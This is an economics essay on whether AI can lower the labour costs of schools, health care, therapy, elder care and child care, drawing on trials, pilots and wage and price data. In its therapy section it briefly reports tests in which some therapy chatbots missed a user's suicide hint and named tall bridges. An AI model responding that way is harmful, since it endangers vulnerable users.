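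The textbooks had official status for one term. On 4 August 2025, after a change of government, the National Assembly passed a bill that reclassified them as optional "education materials" (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes bill to switch AI-driven textbooks into 'education materials'*, 2025). The new definition of a textbook includes printed books and e-books but excludes learning software that uses AI (Choi, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, 2025).

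Take-up had been low even before the vote. The Asia Business Daily reported that the publishers put it at 32%, at a rally where they complained that the country was wasting 1.2 trillion won of public money. The newspaper's later report, *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*, expected use to drop to 2–3% of schools. Schools had been free to refuse the textbooks from the start, but the change of label ended the state's financial support, so they now had to pay for subscriptions from their own budgets.

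Schools had little reason to pay for the AI textbook themselves. A tool can pay for itself if it lets a school employ fewer people, but the textbook added an expense without reducing the number of teachers. Any software that only adds to what teachers do has the same problem, and a new government can easily cut its funding.

Chunjae Education, MiraeN, YBM and other publishers have recently cut developers and other staff, according to 박 (2026), *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times on 29 November. Visang Education spent about 28.2 billion won on research in the first nine months of 2026, 37.3% less than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media cut its research spending by 66%. Both companies' sales and profits rose, so they could have afforded to spend more. A bill to support the industry has stalled. Continued gains in teaching would require somebody to keep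 improving the software, and the South Korean companies that know the national curriculum best are now doing less of this work.

### Alpha School

Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, has gone further than any other well-known school in taking teaching away from adults. CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students* describes the day at its new Chicago campus. Pupils start at 9 a.m. and study maths, reading, writing, language and science on laptops, which Alpha says takes about two hours. They spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The adults, called "guides", don't plan lessons or grade homework.

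Alpha's "AI tutor", the TimeBack platform, assigns each child work at her own level in a variety of educational apps, such as reading passages with questions or maths practice (Piper, 2026, *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*). Co-founder MacKenzie Price told Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, that Alpha uses AI for personalised lesson plans and assessments, "not chatbots".

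Software that teaches the lessons hasn't made Alpha School cheap. Scientific American puts the fees at most campuses at $40,000 to $75,000 a year. Much of that probably pays for things unrelated to teaching, including new buildings and very small campuses. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses, an average of 30 each. But Alpha also spends a lot on staff. It says it pays guides at least $100,000, roughly double the average for teachers around Austin. At 16 pupils per guide, that is $6,250 a pupil, the same as the teacher in the opening example. Alpha seems to have fewer pupils per adult than that, because a parent's account, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, says it has more adults than an ordinary school. Alpha's founders automated the explaining and then spent heavily on people to motivate the children,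 because they regard motivation as the hard part.

Alpha's main promise is that pupils learn twice as fast. Only 42% did so in both maths and reading, according to data it gave The New York Times. Riley (2026), a critic of the school, quotes the newspaper's finding in *The future of education isn't here* that about a fifth of pupils had been at or below the national average in maths, and that only 37% of those doubled their expected growth by winter.

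The target is strange. Piper explains that Alpha sets a pupil's expected gain on a standard test at the median gain of similar pupils. If a third-grader is expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter and gains 14, Alpha counts this as "2x". A strong reader in ninth grade is expected to gain only 0.23 points in a year, so a gain of 2 points, well within ordinary random variation, counts as nearly ninefold growth. Alpha also gives pupils large prizes for doing well on the test. Still, half of all pupils by definition gain less than the median. If 42% of Alpha's pupils gained at least twice the median in both subjects, they are very likely learning faster than average, and Piper thinks the gains are real for children the programme suits.

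It is hard to say how much of this comes from the model, because Alpha chooses its pupils. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Meyer, who works for the curriculum company Amplify, reviewed the school's application pages and interviews with its staff. Applicants spend a trial day at the school. They must never have left another school over behaviour, and they must be "coachable" and want to attend. A public school can't turn away a child who doesn't meet these requirements.

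### The same model with public money

The Texas Tribune's *Alpha School eligible for Texas voucher money despite rejected charter bid* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Alpha's founders had applied to bring the model to charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run, in at least ten states. Only Arizona had agreed. Officials in every state whose files the reporters checked worried about what would happen to the role of teachers, and many doubted that two hours was enough. An official in Utah feared that staff would be closer to "a life coach" than a teacher.

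Arizona's Unbound Academy, a free online school, opened in autumn 2025. Meyer compares its first-year results with the targets in its application:

| Share of pupils proficient | Expected at the start | First-year target | Result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

These are dreadful results, but they don't isolate the effect of using AI instead of teachers. The pupils may have started further behind than the founders expected, as Meyer allows, and new schools often struggle in their first year. Online charter schools also had poor results long before they used language models. An online school does save money on a building and on staff to watch the children, but parents have to watch them instead, so the cost of supervision remains.

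Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter, also used the platform. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of its pupils now passed the state exams. The Texas Tribune found that the share reaching the lowest passing level had risen only from 19% to 21%, and the share at grade level had fallen from 10% to zero. The state closed the school, which had been in trouble before Alpha arrived.

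A school with few teachers may not save the public any money. Wikipedia's *Alpha School* describes one charter application that planned about 17 staff for 500 pupils, and $5,500 a pupil for software. At $100,000 each, the staff would cost $3,400 a pupil, bringing the total to $8,900, compared with $6,250 for an ordinary teacher in the opening example. The school would keep nearly all of the saving on teachers if the software licence cost $15, but at $5,500 the saving would go to the supplier. Some of the staff might earn less, and some applications may have had other figures. But the supplier is part of the same group, and at least two state boards objected to the Prices sitting on a charter's board while the school paid their companies.

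Alpha is getting public money in other ways. Most of its more than 30 Texas campuses now qualify for the state's new voucher programme, which pays towards private school fees. According to The Texas Tribune, the state checks only that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, is at least two years old and gives standardised tests every year. More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina also use the platform, Arshad reports. Houston is trying it in two schools, where pupils have spent more time on the apps than planned and had less time for other activities. Houston's superintendent still wants the district to use AI as one of its tools.

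### Falling enrolment and unfilled posts

A district's ratio of pupils to teachers can also fall without any decision by the district, if enrolment drops faster than teachers leave. If the school with 320 pupils and 20 teachers loses 10% of its pupils, it has 14.4 per teacher, and teaching costs $6,944 a pupil instead of $6,250. The 32 children who leave come from every year group, about two from each class, so the school has no empty classroom to close. This is already happening. Arizona's district and charter schools have been losing pupils for five years (Dao 2026, *New report details Arizona's declining public school enrollment*), and American schools as a whole have added staff while their enrolment shrank.

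AI might help most where enrolment is falling. A small school could merge two half-empty year groups into one class, and the software could set each child work at her own level while the teacher moved between them. Mexico's Telesecundaria does something similar with television. The merged class would be no larger than classes were before enrolment fell, so parents and legal limits on class size would be less of an obstacle.

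Districts can also reduce staff by leaving posts unfilled. About 8% of American teachers leave the profession each year. A district that replaced only half of them would go from 16 to 20 pupils per teacher in five to six years without laying anyone off. Unions have much less power to protect vacant posts than filled ones. But the district can't choose which teachers leave, so one school might lose its only physics teacher while another keeps three teachers of a subject few pupils take.

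A school that can't find a physics teacher might put the class on an AI tutor, with an aide or a teacher of another subject in charge. This would satisfy California's new law, since a person is still in charge. The pupils might well learn more than from a string of substitutes, which is often the alternative. But if the arrangement also saves part of a salary, the school has less reason to keep advertising the post.

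## Health care, therapy and the care of children and old people

Software can do much of a school's explaining, but every room still needs an adult. Doctors, therapists, care workers and nursery staff also do a mix of work. Some of it involves information, such as identifying a rash or explaining how to take a drug, and software could do that from anywhere. The rest requires someone to be there to feel an abdomen, lift a patient out of bed or keep a toddler safe. AI can lower the cost of these services only if it can do the information work, if the law allows it to, and if the hours saved reduce what someone pays.

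### A second opinion for four cents

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma therefore provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses a language model to check their notes as they type. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up that blocks the screen until the officer acknowledges it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. After the tool flagged his fast heart rate, the officer listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, probably caused by a heart defect.

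Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool in 16 Penda clinics in 2025. They randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who between them saw 9,691 patients, and checked two weeks later whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had died or still had symptoms. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, and one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a real difference of this kind, because treatment in primary care rarely fails.

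The decisions recorded in the officers' notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of 39,849 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran that study, but its results agree with the trial's.

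Like the pupils who ignored Khanmigo, the officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel rated 92% of a sample of red alerts as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed fewer than 20% of them and disregarded 23%. The tool ran on GPT-4o, so a current model would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't help much if officers still didn't follow it.

The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool saved no labour. It cost four cents per patient, and officers who had it prescribed about 15 cents less in antibiotics per patient. Letting lower-paid workers do the jobs of higher-paid ones would save much more. If AI advice brought clinical officers up to a doctor's standard, patients could get judgment as good as a doctor's for an officer's wage, and rich countries could try the same with nurses. That saving would be a one-off, though, and the trial didn't compare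 officers with doctors, so we don't know how close they came to a doctor's standard.

### Where the note-taking time goes

American clinics have adopted a different tool, the AI scribe, much faster. It listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note that the doctor would otherwise type. Doctors like it. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 doctors, found that those with a scribe reported less exhaustion, although they used it in only about a third of visits. One of the two products tested cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other made no clear difference.

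Three larger, non-randomised studies examined how the time saved affected visits and billing. American insurers price a doctor's work in relative value units. A short, simple visit earns 1.30 units and a long, complex one 2.80.

| Study | Clinicians | Time on notes | Extra visits | Billed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, five hospital systems | 1,800 with scribes, 6,770 without | 10% less | 0.5 a week | $167 more a month |
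| Holmgren and colleagues, University of California, San Francisco | 698 with scribes, 867 without | not measured | 0.8 a week | 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year |
| Aslim and colleagues, one large hospital network | 1,868 | less | 5 to 6 a month | 21% more units |

The first row comes from Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the second from Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues' *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), and the third from Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin's *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (2026).

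In the five hospital systems, the 10% saving came to 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients. A doctor with four full clinic days would save a little over an hour a week, enough for three 20-minute visits. But the clinicians fitted in only half a visit more a week. Their days don't seem to have got much shorter, since they spent as much time on records outside working hours as clinicians without a scribe. As with the teachers who saved 49 minutes a week on planning, the spare minutes were probably too scattered to be put to any measurable use.

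Billing rose faster than visits. In San Francisco, doctors with scribes saw 2.8% more patients but billed 5.8% more work units, according to UCSF. The gap is larger in the third study, where billed work rose by 35 units a month. The increase would have been only about 20 units even if all the extra visits had been long and complex and three more visits a month had moved from the short category to the long one. New patients and procedures earn more units, so this doesn't prove that billing was inflated. Aslim and colleagues argue that scribes record care that doctors used to leave out of their notes, but didn't test this. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't distinguish extra care from fuller coding in their own data.

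### Who ends up paying for fuller notes

PwC already blamed this kind of software when it forecast rising medical costs. Axios reports that insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that visits were being coded as more complex, especially in 2025 as scribes spread. The institute's director told Advisory Board (2026) that people on both sides said privately it was "quite clear" scribes were the reason.

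Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers, reported that the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia after blood loss rose from 4% to 12.3% at some hospitals between 2022 and 2025, while blood transfusions hardly changed (Fortune, 2026). Auditors of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the criteria for the diagnosis. The association's data partner estimated the total cost of AI-assisted coding at $2.3 billion over three years (HFMA, 2026), which is tiny beside the roughly $5 trillion that Americans spend on health care every year.

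Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simple cases out of hospitals, and notes that insurers have also been caught exaggerating how ill their members are. Ageing can't explain a tripling of anaemia among new mothers, but other evidence supports the hospitals. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that the share of new-patient visits billed as complex rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at six hospital systems between 2018 and 2024. Scribes were not yet common for much of that period, and the coding rules changed in 2021.

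Insurers can respond by paying for some visits at a lower level or by cutting their rates for everyone. A general cut would cancel the hospitals' gain, but it would also lower pay for doctors who don't use scribes and give them a reason to start. *Policy brief*, an article on this "coding arms race", notes that scribe companies now advertise higher revenue as well as less typing. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to work out how much of any rise in spending comes from extra patients and how much from coding.

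### What software may do without a doctor

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. A chatbot can suggest a diagnosis, but state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, so many patients still need an appointment.

Utah has made an exception through its Office of AI Policy, which can agree with the agency that regulates a profession to relax a rule for one product for a limited time. In January 2026 the office let a chatbot called Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)). Each renewal costs the patient $4. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and will then review a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

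In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, the software would have renewed about six prescriptions that a doctor would not have. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

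Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state to object to the prescription-renewal programme, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answers their letter. They had learned of the programme from the news and were worried about side effects and drug interactions, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Pharmacists pointed out that they can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more blood pressure tablets, but the chatbot can't (Drug Topics, 2026), so even a renewal can require an in-person check.

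Utah went further in October 2026, when it let an AI write initial prescriptions for mild and moderate acne. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), patients scan their faces with an app that costs $4.99 a month, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month.

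These two programmes remove labour from both the work and the price. If a doctor takes three minutes to check a renewal and her time costs $150 an hour, checking every renewal costs $7.50 each, and checking one in ten costs an average of 75 cents per renewal. But acne creams and repeat prescriptions are a small part of medicine, and few other places allow such programmes. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but other states may not recognise the prescriptions. Oregon, by contrast, has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. A bill that would let AI prescribe nationwide, with the approval of the state and the FDA, was before a House committee in early 2025 (ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe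 Drugs* (2025)).

### A growing share of jobs

So far, none of this has visibly slowed hiring. Health and social care now accounts for 14% to 15% of jobs in the United States, Britain and Japan, and since the end of 2023 it has added jobs three to four times as fast as those economies as a whole, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025). Ageing explains much of this growth, and AI might have slowed it a little without anyone noticing.

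In his speech on medical inflation, Liu cites a 2022 estimate by Harvard economists that existing AI could cut American health spending by 5% to 10% within five years. He also says that from 1980 to 2022, health spending grew by 7.4% a year and the economy by 5.4%. At that pace, the saving would hold health care's share of the economy steady for about two and a half to five years before it rose again.

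### Therapy

Talking therapy is nearly all conversation, so in theory it is the service most exposed to language models. Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues written for the purpose, was the first of its kind to be tested in a randomised trial. In the trial, published in 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

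Among the depressed participants, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, an effect size above 0.8 SD. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot. Its users spent about six hours each with the chatbot, roughly as long as eight therapy sessions, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

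People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. The trial also involved a good deal of human help. Staff monitored the conversations, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times, for example when it gave medical advice.

In another 2025 trial, Liana Spytska randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones either to daily use of a chatbot called Friend or to three 60-minute sessions a week with a psychotherapist. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist. The chatbot achieved about two thirds of the improvement with a tiny fraction of the labour, but this was one small trial with no untreated group.

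AI therapy could save a lot of staff time even if a person checked every conversation. If reading a conversation takes a third as long as having it, a staff member could check a Therabot user's six hours of conversation in two hours, compared with the eight hours needed to deliver a course of therapy. Cutting staff time by three quarters would offset 70 years of wage growth at 2% a year. Checking only the conversations that software flags would save more.

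Some states have forbidden AI therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that lets licensed therapists use AI for notes and scheduling but bars AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban two months earlier. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and protect users' data. It had already made an agreement with ElizaChat, an app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

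Supporters of the bans argue that a chatbot, unlike a therapist, has no licence to lose if it harms a client. They can also cite tests by Stanford researchers in which a user mentioned losing a job and asked for the tallest bridges in New York. Some therapy chatbots missed the hint of suicide and named a bridge. Opponents reply that the alternative for many people is a waiting list, as it was in the Therabot trial, or no help at all. The bans also apply mainly to products sold as therapy, so people in Illinois can still confide in ChatGPT. The law may therefore keep out chatbots that researchers have tested as therapy and leave people with ones that haven't been tested for this purpose.

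### Care of old people

Nursing home residents need help to wash, dress, eat, use the toilet and turn over in bed. Software can write up records and sensors can replace some night rounds, but most of the paid hours go on physical work. Robots are therefore more relevant than chatbots, and Japan has subsidised them for over a decade.

Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston studied 860 Japanese nursing homes, using differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. The robots were mostly lifting aids, walking aids and bed sensors. Homes that adopted them employed more care workers, mainly on part-time contracts, and found it easier to keep their staff. Quality also improved, with fewer bed sores and less use of restraints. In Bowen's terms, the robots enhanced output without reducing staff. They made the work bearable enough for homes to fill their posts, which is valuable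 in a country short of carers.

The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. Staff soon gave up on the lifting machine because it took too long to wheel from room to room. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise classes, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements before the residents would join in.

Savings also depend on regulators allowing fewer staff. Japanese care homes generally have to employ one carer or nurse for every three residents. Since April 2024, some private homes that use monitoring devices and other technology may employ 0.9 for every three. If a home uses the whole allowance, its care labour falls by 10%, but wage growth of 2% a year would cancel the saving in a little over five years. The United States has moved towards less regulation for reasons unrelated to AI. A 2024 rule would have required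 about three and a half hours of nursing per resident per day, but a court struck it down and the government repealed it in December 2025.

A robot that could do the physical work would change this calculation, but the closest ones are prototypes. In early 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo showed Reuters a 150-kilogram humanoid called AIREC that could roll a person onto their side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent bed sores. They expected it to be ready for care homes around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen, about two and a half years' pay for a Japanese care worker. A machine that lasted ten years and did half of one carer's work would pay for itself. It would also turn part of the service into a manufactured good, whose price could fall year after year. However, handling a frail person with dementia who doesn't want to be touched is much harder than rolling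 over a volunteer in a laboratory.

### Child care

Parents pay nurseries to supervise their children, and the law limits how many children each adult can look after. Many American states require one adult for every four babies. England requires one for every three children under two, one for every five two-year-olds, and one for every eight or thirteen older children, depending on the staff's qualifications. Only adults who are present count towards these ratios, so nurseries can't use software to meet them.

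Suppose a baby room is open for 10 hours a day, 250 days a year, and its carer costs $20 an hour. That comes to $50,000 a year, or $12,500 for each of four babies. If AI saved her half an hour of paperwork a day that she did while the babies slept, the nursery would save nothing, because it would still need her there. If she did the paperwork after closing time, the nursery would save $625 per baby a year. That is 5% of the $12,500, and wage growth would cancel it out in two and a half years.

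Raising the number of babies per carer has a much bigger effect. With five babies instead of four, the cost per baby falls to $10,000. But monitors and cameras give a regulator little reason to allow this. They can warn a carer that a baby has stopped breathing, but they can't help her pick up two crying babies at once or carry five out of a burning building. When England raised its limit for two-year-olds from four to five per adult in 2023, ministers said this could cut parents' fees by up to 15%. In a survey by the Early Years Alliance, which represents nurseries, only 2% of providers expected to charge less. Many were short of money and would have kept the saving.

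Even the teaching in a nursery may depend on a person. In a 2003 experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, American babies who played with Mandarin speakers for 12 sessions learned to distinguish sounds that English doesn't use, while babies who watched the same speakers on video did not. In a later experiment, toddlers did learn new words over a live video call, so children may learn because somebody responds to them. AI can respond too, and an AI toy might one day teach a two-year-old new words, but her parents would still have to pay someone to look after her.

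### Which services depend most on presence

Labour makes up most of the cost of all these services, but they differ in how many of the paid hours require a worker to be there in person.

| Rank | Service | Work that needs a person there | Work that software could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care of babies and toddlers | Almost all of it | Records and messages to parents |
| 2 | Care of frail old people | Washing, lifting, feeding, toileting | Records, some night checks, some company |
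| 3 | Hospital and clinic care | Nursing, examinations, operations | Notes, and much of diagnosis and advice |
| 4 | Therapy | Unclear | Perhaps most of the conversation |
| 5 | Simple prescriptions and renewals | An occasional measurement | Nearly everything except spot checks |

Child care ranks above the care of old people because a sleeping baby still needs an adult nearby, whereas a sensor can monitor a sleeping 85-year-old. Robots could also move the care of old people down the list, since much of that work is lifting and turning people, while nobody is proposing a robot to look after babies.

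Hospital and clinic care is in the middle because it combines work that is almost purely information, such as a radiologist reading a scan, with work that is mostly being present with patients, such as a nurse's shift on a ward. Hospitals account for nearly a third of American health spending, so even if AI provided perfect diagnoses for free, the largest part of the bill would still go to people at the bedside.

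Therapy's position is the least certain. It takes more human time per patient than a doctor's visit, and it would rank near the top if patients got better mainly because a particular person cared about them. The Therabot results suggest that many people improve without such a person, at least over a few weeks and compared with people on a waiting list. If longer trials against human therapists have similar results, therapy will be the first of these services in which software can replace most of the labour in the core work.

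## Wages, spending and growth when AI speeds up other work

Schools compete with other employers for graduates, so AI can change the cost of a lesson without being used in classrooms. In Baumol's 1967 model, AI that speeds up other work can only raise that cost, because the model assumes that pay everywhere rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. But AI may hold down graduates' pay even as it speeds up other work, which would break that assumption.

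### Two directions for teachers' pay

If AI makes engineers and accountants much more productive and employers compete for them, their pay rises. Some teachers then leave for those jobs, and schools have to pay more to keep the rest, even if the schools don't use AI themselves.

Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that AI learns from records, and that no record contains what a teacher senses when a pupil has stopped listening. As AI makes other work cheaper, spending moves towards tasks that need this kind of skill, and because few people have it, their pay rises. He calls this effect the "Baumol channel".

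AI could also replace many graduates instead of making them more valuable. Their pay would then stagnate or fall, teaching would look better by comparison, and schools could fill their posts without raising pay. Most of the gains from AI would go to its owners.

The earlier example of a teacher who costs $100,000 a year, with 16 pupils per teacher, shows how far apart these outcomes are. If her productivity doesn't change and her pay follows that of other graduates, this is what she costs after 20 years, in today's prices:

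| Growth in graduates' real pay | Cost of a teacher | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | $219,000 | $13,700 |
| 2% a year | $149,000 | $9,290 |
| None | $100,000 | $6,250 |
| −1% a year | $82,000 | $5,110 |

The economy could be growing equally fast in all four cases. If graduates' real pay stands still while machines produce more of everything else, lessons stop getting more expensive relative to other goods. That would end cost disease in the strict sense, but few teachers would welcome it, because their own pay would not be rising.

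Teachers' pay might not fall with other graduates' pay, though. If other graduates' pay fell by 10% and American teachers' pay stayed where it was, the 25.2% gap between them would narrow to about 17%. Schools would get more and better applicants but spend as much as before.

Whether graduates gain or lose from AI depends on how much of their job it takes over. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gave two examples in his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating it makes the rest of their work more valuable. Driving is an Uber driver's whole job, so self-driving cars lower drivers' pay.

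Wages also depend on which part of a job technology takes over. *What will be scarce?*, by Imas, summarises work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that accounting software took over the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining clerks needed more skill and earned more. Inventory systems took over the hard parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it and pay fell. AI that handles a teacher's paperwork would be like the accounting software. AI that does the explaining would be more like the inventory system, since a cheaper aide could then supervise the class if licensing rules allowed.

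### What hiring and pay show so far

Neither effect on teachers' pay is clearly visible yet. Wong cites two 2025 studies, by Hampole and colleagues and by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found almost no change through 2024 in the earnings of experienced workers in AI-exposed occupations. But hiring of early-career workers shrank. Schools recruit from the same pool of new graduates, so a weak job market for graduates should help schools recruit before it affects pay scales.

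This may be happening in England. Worth (2026), in *What next for teacher hiring now that targets are being met?*, credits "a mix of market forces" for much healthier teacher recruitment. Those forces needn't include AI, and falling pupil numbers can also make recruitment targets easier to hit. The government has responded by cutting training bursaries. Lucas (2026), in *DfE slashes most teacher training bursaries again*, reports that it will pay them in eight subjects in 2027, down from 13, and that the bursary for maths, physics, chemistry and computing will drop from £29,000 to £18,000.

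The bursary cuts will test how much the supply of teachers has improved. While the government had yet to confirm the bursaries, teacher-training applications were 19% lower than a year earlier, with the biggest falls in shortage subjects (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *ITT applications down 19% amid bursaries uncertainty*). Many applicants were probably waiting to hear what they would get. If enough physics graduates still apply with a bursary of £18,000, they have become cheaper to recruit, whatever the reason.

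There is also little sign yet that AI is raising pay across the economy. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) report in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that American labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries account for most of the gain. Productivity rose faster in industries that adopted more AI, but adoption explains little of the overall rise.

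AI use is concentrated outside the personal services. Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* finds that writers and other media workers' share of AI use is 12.3 times their share of employment. The ratio is 5.5 for university teachers, but only 0.3 for school teachers and 0.2 for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. If AI raises productivity roughly where people use it most, schools and hospitals will fall further behind in productivity.

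### What industry prices show

Cost disease would also show up in prices, with those in industries that use AI falling relative to the rest. Highfill and Samuels (2026) looked for this in a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. They sorted 61 private industries by how many of their firms reported in Census surveys that they used AI, and counted the top quarter as AI-intensive. In 2022 and 2023, prices rose by 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others.

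Part of that gap is older than the current wave of AI. Between 1998 and 2021, prices rose by 1.2% a year in the same AI-intensive industries and 2.2% in the others. After allowing for earlier trends, Highfill and Samuels estimate that prices in AI-intensive industries rose about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than they otherwise would have. Labour costs added 1.1 points a year less to prices in these industries and capital costs added about 1 point more, though the capital figure could be due to chance. The study counts whatever the inputs don't explain as productivity growth, so by its method, faster productivity growth accounts for most of the gap. Nordhaus found the same pattern in the older accounts.

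The share of revenue that went to workers in AI-intensive industries also fell, by about 1.1 points a year relative to other industries. The data therefore offer slight evidence of both effects on teachers. The products of AI-intensive industries became relatively cheaper, which makes lessons relatively more expensive, and workers received a smaller share of those industries' revenue, which would hold down teachers' pay.

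AI is unlikely to have caused much of this. Highfill and Samuels (2026) report in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that only 5.2% of firms used AI in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023. Energy and materials prices were also unusually volatile in those years, and the industries that use little AI include mining, farming and construction. Highfill and Samuels don't claim a causal effect.

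The accounts provide even less evidence about schools. Private education counted as AI-intensive in 2022 but not in 2018, and the analysis excludes government, including public schools. The same paper found a shift towards younger, less educated workers in AI-intensive industries, which is hard to reconcile with the studies that found less hiring of beginners.

Newer data should be more informative. In April, BEA (2026) extended the accounts to 2024. TechInformed (2026) reports that just over 21% of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, four times the share in 2022.

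### How a few slow tasks can hold back an economy

AI's effect on teachers' pay depends partly on how much faster it makes the whole economy grow. Several economists think that work like teaching will limit that growth.

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which machines take over one task after another. An automated task becomes cheap, so its share of spending falls, while the share going to tasks that still need people rises. Work that is essential but hard to improve eventually limits how fast the economy grows, as in Baumol's model. But if AI automated every task, including the search for new ideas, growth could explode.

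Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, quantify this argument. They treat every task as a weak link. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, no amount of one task can replace a missing one. For example, a school with no adults can't open, however many worksheets it has.

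They ask what would happen if AI did some set of tasks in unlimited quantities for nothing. If s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity, then

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this, or one third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that someone could do at a computer.

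| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited free software | Gain from unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (their preferred value) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These gains are very small at an elasticity of 0.3 but grow quickly at higher values. The elasticity's value in an economy that uses AI widely is uncertain.

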